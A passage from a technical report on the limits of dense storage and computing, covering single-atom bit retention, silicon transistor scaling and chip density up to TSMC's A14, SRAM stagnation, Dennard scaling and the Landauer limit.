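where E is the height of the barrier, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and t₀ is roughly the time between one chance to cross and the next. For magnetic bits, a nanosecond is a common assumption for t₀. Ten years is about 3.2 × 10⁸ seconds, so the exponential has to equal 3.2 × 10¹⁷. The natural logarithm of that number is about 40, which means that the barrier has to be 40 times kT. At 300 kelvin kT is 0.026 electronvolts, so the barrier must be slightly over 1 electronvolt.

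A bit stored in an atom's position needs a higher barrier, because atoms in a solid vibrate around 10¹³ times a second and each vibration gives the atom a chance to escape. With t₀ at 10⁻¹³ seconds, keeping the bit for ten years requires a barrier of about 50 kT, or 1.3 electronvolts. The next table applies the formula at 300 kelvin. It uses each group's barrier and t₀ where the group gives them, and a t₀ of one nanosecond for the magnetic bits.

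| Bit | Barrier (electronvolts) | Calculated retention at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| Holmium atom on magnesium oxide | about 0.1 | about 40 nanoseconds |
| Dysprosium molecule of 2025 | 0.23 | about 7 microseconds |
| Gap in chlorine on copper | 0.3 | about 2 nanoseconds |
| Silicon atom on gold-treated silicon | 1.2 | about 5 months |
| Missing hydrogen atom on silicon | 1.46 | about 500 years |

Only the hydrogen memory retains a bit for more than ten years. The two silicon memories do far better than the others because moving an atom requires breaking or stretching strong chemical bonds, while reversing one atom's magnetism takes much less energy. Retention is also very sensitive to small changes in temperature. Bennewitz and colleagues calculated that their silicon atoms would hold a bit for two to three years, using a kT of 0.025 electronvolts, which corresponds to 290 kelvin. Warming the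 room by ten degrees shortens the retention to the five months in the table.

The holmium barrier in the table is inferred from measurements by Natterer, Donati and colleagues (2017) in *Thermal and magnetic field stability of holmium single atom magnets*. In a strong opposing field, the atoms kept their direction for minutes at 35 kelvin but flipped after about 66 seconds on average at 45 kelvin. With t₀ at a nanosecond, the flip time at 45 kelvin implies a barrier of about 0.1 electronvolts. Above 50 kelvin, the atoms also move to sites where they no longer hold a magnetic direction. *Single Atom Magnets on Thermally Stable Adsorption Sites* (2026) studies dysprosium, another rare-earth metal, on a base of sodium chloride, where the atoms occupy more stable sites.

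The 500-year figure for hydrogen on silicon is also a calculation. Achal and colleagues watched their memory for 72 hours at 4.5 kelvin and saw no unwanted change, but at that temperature a barrier of only 0.02 electronvolts would have been enough to prevent one. Earlier experiments by other groups, which they cite, provide better support. Those groups measured the barrier and found such structures stable at room temperature and well above it. It is therefore plausible that a bit can last for years without cooling, although the memory itself did not run at room temperature.

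Using more atoms raises the barrier, which can preserve a magnetic bit at room temperature. Loth's group expected 150 to 200 iron atoms to be enough, depending on the account. If the barrier grew in proportion to the number of atoms, raising the 12-atom bit's limit from 5 to 300 kelvin would take 60 times as many atoms, or about 700. The group's estimate would therefore hold only if the 12-atom bit has a higher barrier than its 5-kelvin limit suggests.

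Chemists have instead tried to raise the barrier around a single magnetic atom by building a molecule around it. They test these molecules for hysteresis, in which the magnetism lags behind a changing magnetic field and so preserves a trace of the past. *Magnetic hysteresis up to 80 kelvin in a dysprosium metallocene single-molecule magnet* described the first of these molecules to show hysteresis above 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Emerson-King, Gransbury and colleagues (2025) raised the limit by 20 kelvin in *Soft magnetic hysteresis in a dysprosium amide–alkene complex up to 100 kelvin*. According to that paper's abstract, the new molecule's magnetism changes up to 100 times more slowly above 90 kelvin than that of the best earlier molecules.

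The molecule would be less useful as a memory than its record temperature suggests. Hysteresis shows that magnetism persists while the field changes, which takes much less than ten years. At low temperatures, this molecule loses its magnetism faster than some older designs do, through processes that the barrier-crossing formula leaves out. Emerson-King, Atkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Axial dysprosium cyclopentadienyl-amide single-molecule magnets with hysteresis up to 92 kelvin*, aimed to fix this by combining features of both designs. When the University of Manchester announced the work in September 2026, it still described data storage as a future use. These molecules also use far more than one atom per bit, since the formula of the 2025 molecule includes more than 100 atoms.

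### What separates these memories from a product

The need for vacuum and cooling is the most obvious obstacle, though perhaps not the hardest. Stray gas would contaminate the surfaces, and at higher temperatures the microscope's tip drifts away from its target. Achal's group found that with a microscope that had not settled, only about 35% of removals in one pattern were accurate. Regularly checking the position against a reference image raised this to over 85%, and the operator could then repair the remaining errors. The group suggested writing the memory at low temperature and using it at room temperature.

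Speed is a much bigger problem, because one tip handles one bit at a time. Rewriting 64 bits in two minutes is about one bit every two seconds. A terabyte has 8 trillion bits, so a single tip would need about 475,000 years to fill it at that rate. Bennewitz and colleagues pointed to an existing array of 1,024 tips, but even if every tip worked as fast as Kalff's, filling a terabyte would take over 460 years. Reading could be faster, since Kalff and colleagues thought that faster electronics could read about a million bits a second. At that rate, one tip would read a terabyte in about three months.

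Commercial chips avoid this delay by running wires to every cell, but wires are far wider than an atom. Achal's bits are less than 0.8 nanometres across and take up 0.59 square nanometres each. If each bit sat where two wires crossed, and the wires were 20 nanometres apart, it would take up 400 square nanometres. The density would fall from 1,100 to 1.6 terabits per square inch, removing almost all the benefit of using atoms. Simmons's group has made atomic-scale wires by placing phosphorus in silicon, but it used the same slow type of microscope.

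A large memory also needs much more reliable bits than a small one. If each missing hydrogen atom moves once in 500 years on average, a pattern with 62 of them should last about eight years before its first error. A terabyte memory with 4 trillion of them would have an error every four milliseconds. Error-correcting codes could fix these errors if the machine kept rereading and repairing its contents, but a single tip could not do that. Manufacturing defects add to the errors, and Kalff's group had to mark 12% of its blocks unusable because of flaws in the surface.

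### Atomic memories and commercial storage

The clear advantage of the atomic memories is their density. The iron-atom memory used nine square nanometres per bit, or about 72 terabits per square inch. The silicon-atom memory stored 250 terabits per square inch, Kalff's 502 and Achal's 1,100. Kalff's group reported that its density was three orders of magnitude higher than that of the best hard disks of 2016.

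The lead over storage on sale in 2026 is smaller. In round numbers, hard disks store more than one terabit per square inch. The densest flash chips, which keep data without power in phones and solid-state drives, store more than ten by stacking hundreds of layers of cells, each far larger than an atom. DRAM, the main working memory of computers, stores less than one terabit per square inch. By these figures, Achal's memory is under 1,100 times as dense as a hard disk and under 110 times as dense as the best flash. SRAM, the fast memory on processor chips, is much less dense. *Color-Rule-Function Encoding for Combinatorial Memory* (2026) gives its expected limit as about 0.06 terabits per square inch.

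Comparing atoms per bit is less reliable than comparing areas. DESY stated that a hard disk of 2012 used more than half a billion atoms per byte, or over 60 million per bit, whereas Spiria gave 100,000 per bit for magnetic storage in 2017. The figures differ about 600-fold, which is more than disks improved in those five years. According to DESY, a disk bit covered about 100 times the area of the iron-atom bit, or some 900 square nanometres, enough for roughly 10,000 surface atoms. DESY's figure would therefore have to include thousands of layers of atoms under each bit.

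### Was 2020 a realistic date?

If the forecast means that the state of one atom can hold one bit, laboratories fulfilled it early. Bennewitz's group did this with silicon in 2002, and Natterer's group did it with the magnetism of holmium in 2016. But de Garis needed a material in which every atom stores a bit, and nobody had come close to that by 2020. Even in Achal's memory, each bit takes up four surface sites, and the silicon crystal underneath stores no data.

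The forecast was wrong for mass memory. The 8,128 bits of 2016 would have to double about 30 times to reach one terabyte. The main obstacle is manufacturing, and cheaper cooling or a better magnetic atom would not remove it. Eigler said in 2012 that he knew of no economical way to manufacture anything with that much control over where the atoms go. Zyvex Labs is trying to develop one. Its paper *Digital atomic scale fabrication an inverse Moore's Law* argues that atom-by-atom manufacturing could eventually improve exponentially, but predicts a slow start in a few niche markets.

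## How far silicon transistors have shrunk and what stops them

In the most advanced commercial chips of 2026, a transistor's gate is roughly 15 nanometres long, or 50 to 60 silicon atoms, and that length has changed little over several generations. Chipmakers still fit more transistors into each square millimetre than they did in 2020, mostly by changing the transistor's shape and packing its parts more tightly. Gate length has stalled and density is growing more slowly because of how a gate controls current.

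### How a field-effect transistor switches

Digital chips use field-effect transistors, in which a gate controls a channel through an electric field. A thin insulator separates the gate from the channel. In an n-type transistor, the source and drain contain impurity atoms, or dopants, that supply free electrons. The channel between them acts as an energy barrier that few electrons can cross. A positive voltage on the gate lowers the barrier, and current flows. A p-type transistor conducts when the gate voltage is low. Chipmakers pair the two types so that one is off whenever the other is on, and little current flows except during switching.

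No transistor turns off completely, because heat gives a few electrons enough energy to cross the barrier. Their share is about exp(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. Lowering the gate voltage raises the barrier by the same amount at best, so at room temperature the leakage falls at most tenfold for every 60 millivolts (kT/e × ln 10, where e is the electron's charge). The same exponential determines how long a single atom can hold a bit.

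Real transistors need somewhat more gate voltage than the theoretical minimum to cut leakage tenfold. IBM's experimental stacked transistors need about 70 millivolts, according to VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026). At that rate, a swing of 0.35 volts cuts leakage by a factor of 100,000. If the gate controls the channel less well and the transistor needs 100 millivolts per tenfold cut, the same swing reduces leakage by a factor of only about 3,000. A chip with tens of billions of transistors cannot tolerate that much extra leakage.

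### What fails as the gate gets shorter

The first of three problems came from the dopants in the channel, which older transistors relied on to set the voltage at which they switched. Dopants land at random, so their number varies between transistors by about the square root of the average. Suppose the channel has one dopant atom per 1,000 cubic nanometres. A cube 100 nanometres on a side then holds 1,000 of them, give or take 32, or 3%. A 50-nanometre cube holds 125, give or take 11, or 9%. A 20-nanometre cube holds only eight, give or take three, so neighbouring transistors switch at noticeably different voltages.

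This variation becomes serious below a gate length of about 50 nanometres. Chipmakers largely avoided it by leaving the channel almost free of dopants and making it thin enough for the gate to control without them. Lo expected the falling number of impurities per transistor to end the trend by about 2020, but with this design the number did not have to fall to one.

The second problem is that the gate loses control. The drain has an electric field too, and in a short channel that field reaches the barrier near the source and lowers it even when the gate is off. A standard approximation for how far the drain's field reaches is

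λ = √(εₛ tₛ tₒ / (n εₒ)),

where tₛ is the thickness of the silicon channel, tₒ is the thickness of the insulator, and n is the number of sides of the channel that the gate covers. The ratio εₛ/εₒ compares how silicon and the insulator respond to an electric field, and is about 3 for silicon dioxide. As a rule of thumb, the gate should be at least five times as long as λ. The table applies the rule to a channel 5 nanometres thick with a 1-nanometre insulator.

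| Shape of the channel | Sides under the gate | λ | Shortest gate (5λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin flat layer | 1 | 3.9 nm | 19 nm |
| Fin | 3 | 2.2 nm | 11 nm |
| Nanosheet | 4 | 1.9 nm | 10 nm |

Ordinary flat transistors did worse than the design in the table's first row. Their channel was the top of a thick wafer, so current could leak through silicon far below the gate. They began to have problems at gate lengths of about 25 to 30 nanometres.

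According to the formula, a thinner insulator is also better, but electrons tunnel through silicon dioxide once it is only about a nanometre thick. From about 2007, chipmakers replaced it with hafnium-based materials, which transmit the gate's field just as well in a thicker layer.

Tunnelling from source to drain is the last problem, and it sets in abruptly. For a simple rectangular barrier of length L, the chance that an electron tunnels through is about exp(−2κL). If the barrier is 0.3 electronvolts high and an electron's effective mass in silicon is about a fifth of its normal mass, 2κ is about 2.5 per nanometre. About nine in a million electrons have enough thermal energy to leak over the same barrier. Tunnelling adds less than 1% to this thermal leakage at 7 nanometres and about 40% at 5 nanometres. At 3 nanometres, tunnelling is about 60 times as large as the thermal leakage. A better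 model would shift these lengths by a nanometre or two, but the estimate agrees with the 5 nanometres that Brooks gave as the limit.

Gates in commercial chips are still about three times that length in 2026. Loss of gate control over the current stops them from shrinking below around 10 nanometres, before tunnelling between source and drain becomes the limit.

### Fins, nanosheets and stacked transistors

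Each new transistor design has given the gate more control or used less area. Intel introduced fins at its 22-nanometre node in 2012. A fin is a thin upright ridge of silicon that forms the channel, and the gate covers its top and both sides. Lammers reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips for other firms, used fins from its 16-nanometre node until its 2-nanometre node.

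At 2 nanometres, TSMC turned to nanosheets. These are flat ribbons of silicon, stacked one above another, and the gate surrounds each ribbon completely. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* explains that this improves control of the channel and lets designers trade speed against leakage. Going from three sides to four shortens λ by only 13%, so the stacking matters as well: several ribbons carry more current than one without taking up more of the chip's surface. Samsung adopted nanosheets earlier, at 3 nanometres, but poor yields left it with hardly any customers for that node, according to Ohara (2026), in *Samsungが次世代CFETの試作に成功!*

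Once the gate surrounds the channel, only a thinner channel or insulator can shorten λ further. Silicon conducts poorly in layers a few atoms thick, so researchers are trying materials that naturally form such layers. Imec, a Belgian research centre that works with most large chipmakers, was due to show transistors made from molybdenum disulphide and tungsten diselenide on full-size wafers at the 2026 VLSI Symposium. Their contacts were 50 nanometres apart, no closer than in silicon transistors.

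Chipmakers have also started to move the power wiring under the transistors. Chips traditionally carry all their wires above the transistors, where thick power lines take space from the signal wires. Intel's 18A node already uses the new layout, called backside power delivery. TSMC's first node to use it is A16, which TSMC scheduled for mass production in the last quarter of 2026. According to VLSI Symposium, A16 has a chip density 8 to 10% higher than N2P, an improved version of TSMC's 2-nanometre node, N2.

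Backside power adds cost, and many chips do not need it. TSMC therefore left it out of A14, the successor to N2 planned for 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology*. A variant called A12 will add it in 2029.

A larger change would stack the n-type transistor and its p-type partner one on top of the other. Engineers call this pair a complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET. Ohara explains that there is still plenty of room to build upwards, while area on the chip has become very tight. Stacking makes the pair much taller and cuts its width by a little less than half.

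Samsung built its first CFETs in 2024 with gates 48 nanometres apart, and made simple circuits and memory cells from them in 2025. In 2026 it reduced the spacing to 42 nanometres. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *삼성전자, 업계 최소 크기 ‘수직적층’ 3D 트랜지스터 구현* (2026) reports that the team's next step is to make test circuits and memory, so the 42-nanometre version is still some way from being a product. Intel has demonstrated CFET circuits with a spacing of 45 nanometres.

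Forecasts now put commercial CFETs in the early 2030s. An imec roadmap described by Ohara (2026), in *FinFETを超えるGAA構造の威力!*, puts them in about 2032, after an intermediate design called the forksheet. The forksheet has a wall between its n-type and p-type sheets so that they can sit closer together, but it may never reach production because it saves little space and is hard to build. Ohara (2026), in *TSMCも次世代「CFET」の全貌を披露!*, thinks TSMC will probably go straight to CFETs. Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, reports that by June 2026 imec expected CFETs to become viable at its "0.7 nanometre" node.

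### Printing with extreme ultraviolet light

These structures are practical only if factories can print them. The lens formula given earlier gives a smallest feature of 87 nanometres for light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, with water between the lens and the wafer to raise the aperture to 1.35. Chipmakers can print features about half that size by shaping the light and the mask, and even smaller ones by exposing the wafer several times with slightly shifted patterns. Each extra exposure adds cost and a chance of misalignment.

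Extreme-ultraviolet lithography instead uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin, which turn into a plasma that emits the light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and focuses it with mirrors. With an aperture of 0.33 the formula gives 25 nanometres, and with the 0.55 of the newest "High-NA" machines it gives 15. Chipmakers began selling chips made with extreme-ultraviolet lithography in about 2019.

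One exposure with the older type of machine can therefore print gates 45 nanometres apart. The closest wires are harder to print because they are about half that distance apart. TSMC does not plan to use High-NA machines even for A14, according to SemiWiki's *TSMC A14 Process Technology Wiki*. This suggests that printing with light is no longer the main limit on how close together gates can be.

### Node names and real distances

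Transistor density depends on the gate pitch, the distance from a point on one gate to the same point on the next. The pitch includes the gate, an insulating spacer on each side, and a metal contact to the source or drain. If the pitch is 45 nanometres and the gate is 15, the spacers and contact take up the remaining 30. Thinner spacers let the gate interfere with the contact, and a narrower contact has more electrical resistance. The pitch would therefore stop shrinking well above zero even if the gate were only one atom long.

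TSMC has published no gate pitch for N2. SemiWiki complained that TSMC's 2024 conference paper on the node contained no pitches, no memory cell size and no real units on its graphs. TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density* (2025) repeats a leaked comparison that gives a pitch of 45 nanometres, close to McKenzie's figure of about 50. It also gives a height of 138 nanometres for the standard cells, the ready-made blocks from which designers assemble logic, so both distances are far larger than 2 nanometres.

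For TSMC's 5-nanometre node, N5, analysts generally use a gate pitch of 51 nanometres and a cell height of 210 nanometres. If the leak is right, gates moved only 12% closer together between N5 and N2 while cells became 34% shorter, so shorter cells account for about three quarters of the gain in density. Designers shortened the cells by using fewer fins or narrower sheets in each transistor, packing the wires closer together and moving contacts into gaps between other parts.

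Much of the shrinking since 2020 has therefore come from better use of space. Moore called this "cleverness" in 1975 and thought it was nearly exhausted. It has limits, because a cell needs room for at least one transistor of each type and a few wires.

### Density from 2018 to the announced nodes

Analysts usually estimate logic density with a formula promoted by Mark Bohr of Intel. It combines two common circuits, a NAND gate with four transistors and a flip-flop, which stores one bit between steps of a calculation:

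density = 0.6 × (NAND transistors ÷ NAND area) + 0.4 × (flip-flop transistors ÷ flip-flop area).

A NAND gate is three gate pitches wide. With the leaked dimensions for N2, it covers 3 × 45 × 138 = 18,630 square nanometres, which gives 215 million transistors per square millimetre. Flip-flops pack transistors more tightly, which brings the leaked figure to 236 million. The same formula gives about 138 million for N5.

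Other analysts used higher figures for both nodes. Many assumed 171 million for N5, but Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* says that no chip, including Apple's M1 Max, reached that density. TechInsights put N2 at 313 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared*. The table gives both a lower and a higher estimate where two exist. Its values for A14 and A13 are the N2 estimates scaled by TSMC's announced gains.

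| Node | Volume production | Logic density (million transistors per mm²) | TSMC's claim for the density of a whole chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7 | 2018 | about 91 | |
| Intel 10 nm | 2019 | over 100 | |
| TSMC N5 | 2020 | 138 or 171 | |
| TSMC N3E | 2023 | | 1.3 times N5 |
| TSMC N2 | 2025 | 236 or 313 | over 1.15 times N3E |
| Intel 18A | 2025 | 184 or 238 | |
| Samsung SF2 | 2025 | 231 | |
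| TSMC A16 | late 2026 | | 1.08 to 1.10 times N2P |
| TSMC A14 | 2028 | 290 or 385, calculated | about 1.2 times N2 |
| TSMC A13 | 2029 | 309 or 410, calculated | |

The ratios in the table are more reliable than the absolute values. The two sets of estimates differ by a third on the density of N2, but in both it is about 30% denser than Intel's 18A. From N5 to N2, density grew 1.7 times in the lower estimates and 1.8 times in the higher ones. Since this took five years, either figure means a doubling about every six years. Pairing the lower figure for N5 with the higher one for N2 would wrongly give a doubling about every four years.

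The leak may still be wrong in detail. One participant in Nenni's forum thread, *2nm Leaked Logic Density Comparison from X (Rapidus TSMC, Intel Samsung)*, pointed out that the leaked figures made N2 only 3% denser than TSMC's 3-nanometre node, far below the gain TSMC had announced.

### The pace TSMC has announced

TSMC expects A14 to have 23% more logic density than N2. Mass production of N2 began in late 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026) gives the second half of 2028 for A14, about three years later. If growth continued at that rate, the doubling time would be

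3 years × ln 2 ÷ ln 1.23 ≈ 10 years.

A two-year doubling would have raised density 2.8 times in those three years, an increase of about 180%.

A13, due in 2029, hardly changes this pace. TSMC (2026) describes it as a direct shrink of A14 that saves 6% of the area, which raises density by 6.4% (1 ÷ 0.94 = 1.064). Together with A14's gain, this makes A13 about 31% denser than N2 after four years. At that rate, density would double in about ten years.

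Ohara explains that TSMC gets the saving by printing the whole A14 layout 3% smaller in each direction, which reduces its area by about 6%. He calculates that a wafer would then yield about 57 working chips of 20 by 30 millimetres, a large size, instead of 53. The 3% shrink is small compared with the 30% reduction in length that once defined a node.

TSMC's announcements give different density gains depending on whether density is measured on the designer's layout ("drawn" density) or on the finished silicon. TSMC says A14 has 22% more drawn transistor density than N2P and 23% more logic density on silicon. A13 uses the same layout as A14, so its drawn density is also 22% higher than N2P's, but its logic density is 30% higher because the layout is printed smaller. TSMC also credits N2P with an 11% gain in drawn density from mixing different kinds of standard cell, but no gain in logic density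 on silicon.

### Memory cells that stopped shrinking

Logic density excludes the SRAM on the same chip. An SRAM cell stores one bit in a loop of four transistors, with two more to read and write it. These six transistors are already among the smallest on the chip, and they need to match closely or the cell may lose its bit. Chipmakers shortened logic cells by removing fins, but they couldn't do the same to the densest SRAM cells, which already had only one fin per transistor.

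TSMC's smallest memory cell measured about 0.021 square micrometres on N5 in 2020 and was still about that size on N3 and N2, according to Comptoir Hardware's *TSMC A14* (2026). Its surface has room for about 140,000 silicon atoms, far more than de Garis's one atom per bit.

Reports disagreed about whether N2 had ended this stall. In late 2024 Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* put N2's SRAM cell at about 0.0175 square micrometres, based on a forthcoming TSMC paper. TSMC's abstract for the paper gives only the density of a complete memory block, about 38 million bits per square millimetre, and SemiWiki found no cell size in the paper itself. A few months later, after TSMC gave more details at another conference, Lapedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* reported a cell of 0.021 square micrometres and a density gain of 10%.

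The difference between the two figures can be explained by how much of a memory block the cells fill, with the circuits that operate them taking up the rest. At the previous node, which had a density of 31.8 million bits per square millimetre, cells of 0.021 square micrometres filled about 67% of the block. At the same share, a density of 38 million bits per square millimetre would require cells of about 0.0175 square micrometres, the figure first reported. At that density, cells of 0.021 square micrometres fill about 80%. TSMC therefore seems to have gained density by shrinking the surrounding circuits and leaving the cell unchanged. This can't go on for long, because cells of that size would reach only 48 million bits per square millimetre even if they filled the whole block.

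The cell itself should finally shrink with A14. TSMC is due to present a paper on A14 at the International Electron Devices Meeting, the main annual conference on transistors, which is scheduled for 12 to 16 December 2026 (IEDM, 2026). ITHome's *台积电将于 IEDM 2026 首次公开 A14 工艺细节* (2026) reported before the meeting that the paper gives a cell below 0.017 square micrometres, the smallest in the world. That is about 19% less area than on N2. It would be the first substantial reduction in eight years, and at that average rate density would double only every 26 years.

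The stall in SRAM scaling slows the growth in whole-chip density. TSMC's figures for chip density assume a chip whose area is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits, which handle continuous signals and shrink very little. If logic density doubled while the other two stayed the same, the chip would shrink to 75% of its original area, and its overall density would rise by only a third. Shrinking the logic alone could at most double the chip's original density, because the other circuits take up half the area.

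The same mix of logic, SRAM and analog circuits roughly accounts for TSMC's density claim for A14. Logic and SRAM both become about 23% denser. If the analog circuits stayed the same size, a chip would need about 85% of its former area. That would make it about 18% denser, close to the 20% that TSMC gives.

### Ended, slowed or continued

The growth of density slowed sharply after 2020 but did not end. The size of the slowdown depends heavily on the measure.

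| Measure | Period | Growth | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's transistor density, from section 1 | 1971–2019 | over 500,000 times | about 2.5 years |
| Estimated logic density, N5 to N2 | 2020–2025 | 1.7 to 1.8 times | about 6 years |
| TSMC's chip density, N5 to N2 | 2020–2025 | about 1.5 times | about 9 years |
| SRAM cells, N5 to N2 | 2020–2025 | almost none | no doubling |
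| TSMC's logic density, N2 to A14 | 2025–2028 | 1.23 times | about 10 years |
| TSMC's chip density, N2 to A14 | 2025–2028 | about 1.2 times | about 11 years |

From 2020 to 2025, logic density increased the most and SRAM density the least. Chip density is the fairest single measure because processors need both logic and memory. However, TSMC calculates it for a fixed mix of circuits, so it greatly overstates the gains from N3E and N2 for a processor with a large share of SRAM.

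The rows for A14 depend on TSMC's promises about a node that nobody has yet produced in volume. TSMC has reason to present the node favorably, so the actual gain is more likely to fall short of 23% than to reach the 180% that the old trend would require. A delay would also lengthen the doubling time.

Gate length had nearly stopped shrinking, much as the industry's 2015 roadmap predicted. The roadmap also correctly predicted that density would keep rising. But that roadmap and later ones put the switch to stacking far too early. The 2022 roadmap aimed to move logic into three dimensions in 2025, but CFETs were still laboratory devices in 2026.

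If CFETs reach factories, density could grow faster for a time. Ohara (2026), in *CFETの足を引っ張るPMOSを救え!*, mentions that in 2022 imec studied a CFET cell four wires high with a wire spacing of 16 nanometres. That cell would be 64 nanometres high, less than half the 138 nanometres in the leaked figures for N2. With Samsung's gate pitch of 42 nanometres, it would be about 2.3 times as dense as N2. If that happened in 2032, the doubling time from 2025 would be about six years, the same as for logic between 2020 and 2025. A commercial cell that combined these dimensions might be larger, though, because they come from separate research projects.

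Pairing an n-type and a p-type transistor in this way is a single step, and going further would require more layers of transistors. In flash memory, the chipmakers Kioxia and Sandisk have bonded two arrays of 218 layers each, and they hope to exceed 1,000 layers. Logic is harder to stack because each layer needs high-quality transistors and its own dense wiring, whereas flash makers can etch and fill many simple, identical layers at once. Making the upper transistors also requires heat that can damage those below. IBM has developed a lower transistor that survives more than 900°C, which removes one obstacle, but the finished chip would still have to shed the heat it produces when running.

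## Heat as a limit on dense computing

Every layer of transistors stacked on a chip adds heat, but the surface that carries the heat away stays the same size. Heat limited chips long before chipmakers tried stacking. It stopped clock speeds from rising in the mid-2000s, when a transistor's gate was still more than a hundred atoms long. Heat would be a far more severe limit for the solid block of one-atom bits that de Garis imagined.

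### Dennard scaling

The parts of a circuit hold electric charge, and their capacitance C measures how much they hold per volt. Charging such a part to a voltage V turns ½CV² of energy into heat in the transistor that carries the current, as Thornton (2026) explains in *RENESIS*, a paper on designing low-energy circuits. Discharging the part turns another ½CV² into heat. If both happen in a share α of the clock cycles, and there are f cycles a second, the power is

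P = αCV²f.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out how a transistor's switching power changes when engineers divide its dimensions and voltage by the same factor s. Capacitance is proportional to the area of the gate divided by the thickness of the insulator, so it falls by a factor of s. The electric field in the channel stays the same, so electrons cross the shorter channel at the same speed, and the clock rate can rise by a factor of s. Switching power is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times clock rate, so each transistor's power changes by a factor of (1/s) × (1/s²) × s = 1/s². Since s² times as many transistors fit into the same area, each square millimetre gives off as much heat as before.

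This no longer works if the voltage stays fixed. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which engineers also stop raising the clock rate. The last row assumes five generations that each double the density (s = 1.41).

| Quantity | Voltage falls by s | Voltage fixed, clock rises by s | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 1/s | 1/s | 1/s |
| Power per transistor | 1/s² | unchanged | 1/s |
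| Transistors per area | s² | s² | s² |
| Power per area | unchanged | s² | s |
| Power per area after five generations | unchanged | 32 times | 5.7 times |

American Scientist's *Computers That Can Run Backwards* (2017) warns that doubling the components on a chip could double the heat it produces.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

Chips ran on 5 volts in the 1980s and on slightly more than 1 volt by the mid-2000s. Since then the voltage has fallen only to about 0.7 volts, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). A transistor stays fast at a lower supply voltage only if engineers also lower its threshold, the gate voltage at which it turns on. But lowering the threshold increases leakage by up to tenfold for every 60 millivolts at room temperature, so a drop from 0.4 to 0.2 volts could multiply leakage by up to about 2,150.

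Leakage had been negligible for decades. Ho and colleagues report that it used about 0.01% as much power as switching when chip features were 1 micron wide, and about 10% as much at 0.1 microns. In the early 2000s, industry planners expected leakage to exceed switching power by the end of the decade, but it did not, partly because chipmakers later adopted fins, which leak far less. By the same paper's figures, 80 billion transistors with the leakage of older designs would waste 520 watts, while the same number of low-leakage fins would waste 0.01 watts. Many real chips fall between these figures because designers accept leakier transistors where they need speed. In one 2014 measurement, leakage accounted for less than 2% of a processor's energy, while DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, assumes 20% for planning purposes.

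Fins brought transistors closer to the 60-millivolt limit but could not lower it, so they allowed only a modest further cut in voltage. In theory, a transistor can switch with a 36-millivolt supply, but turning it on would then raise its current only about fourfold. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that the practical minimum is 0.5 volts, with 0.2 needed to keep leakage acceptable and 0.3 to drive enough current.

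### Slower clocks, more cores and idle silicon

If clock rates had kept rising by a factor of 1.41 every two years from 3 gigahertz in 2005, they would have reached 96 gigahertz by 2025. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, runs at 1.83 gigahertz.

Chipmakers turned to several processors, or cores, on one chip because two slower cores can do more work per watt than one fast core. A lower clock rate allows a slightly lower voltage, and power is proportional to the clock rate times the voltage squared. If a designer reduces both by 15%, one core uses 0.85³, or 61%, of its former power. Two such cores use 1.23 times the original power and do up to 1.7 times the work.

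Extra cores do not solve the heat problem in the table's last column. At a fixed clock rate, power per area still rises by a factor of s each generation, so a chip can keep its heat constant only if a smaller share of its transistors switches at any moment. After five generations, that share would be 18% of what it was. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon. DeBenedictis assumes that the active logic covers half of a typical chip.

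### The Landauer limit

Better transistors could reduce the heat of each operation, but not to zero in an ordinary computer. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

In *Physical Limits of Computing*, Frank derives the limit from the reversibility of physics. Erasing a bit of unknown value takes it from either of two possible states to a single fixed state. The laws of physics never merge two distinct states into one, so the difference between them must survive, and it ends up in the random motion of the surroundings. Adding one bit of disorder to surroundings at temperature T takes kT ln 2 of energy, by the definition of temperature.

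Cooling a computer on Earth does not reduce the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. The Landauer limit is 75 times lower at 4 kelvin than at 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator needs about 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin.

The H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and uses 700 watts, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is about 240 million times the Landauer limit for one bit, but this comparison overstates the gap somewhat because an operation erases many bits. By Ho and colleagues' rough figures, a 16-bit multiplier has about 4,800 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch each time. If each switch erased one bit, the minimum would be about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per operation, and the H100 would use some 500,000 times as much. Thornton likewise puts the energy of switching about six orders of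 magnitude above the limit. A chip ten times as efficient as the H100 would still use about 50,000 times the estimated minimum per operation.

### How much efficiency ordinary chips could still gain

Ordinary chips will stop improving well before they reach the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues estimated the stopping point by adding together the minimum energies that the transistors and the wires would need for one operation on 4-bit numbers. They chose 4 bits because some neural networks can work at that precision and because this choice gives an optimistic ceiling.

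One estimate of the transistors' energy use multiplies the energy of one switch by the number of switches per operation. It assumes between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, roughly 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit, because a bit with less energy would flip by accident too often. A bare 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors. If a tenth of them switch, each operation takes 30 switches, and control circuits could raise that to 3,000.

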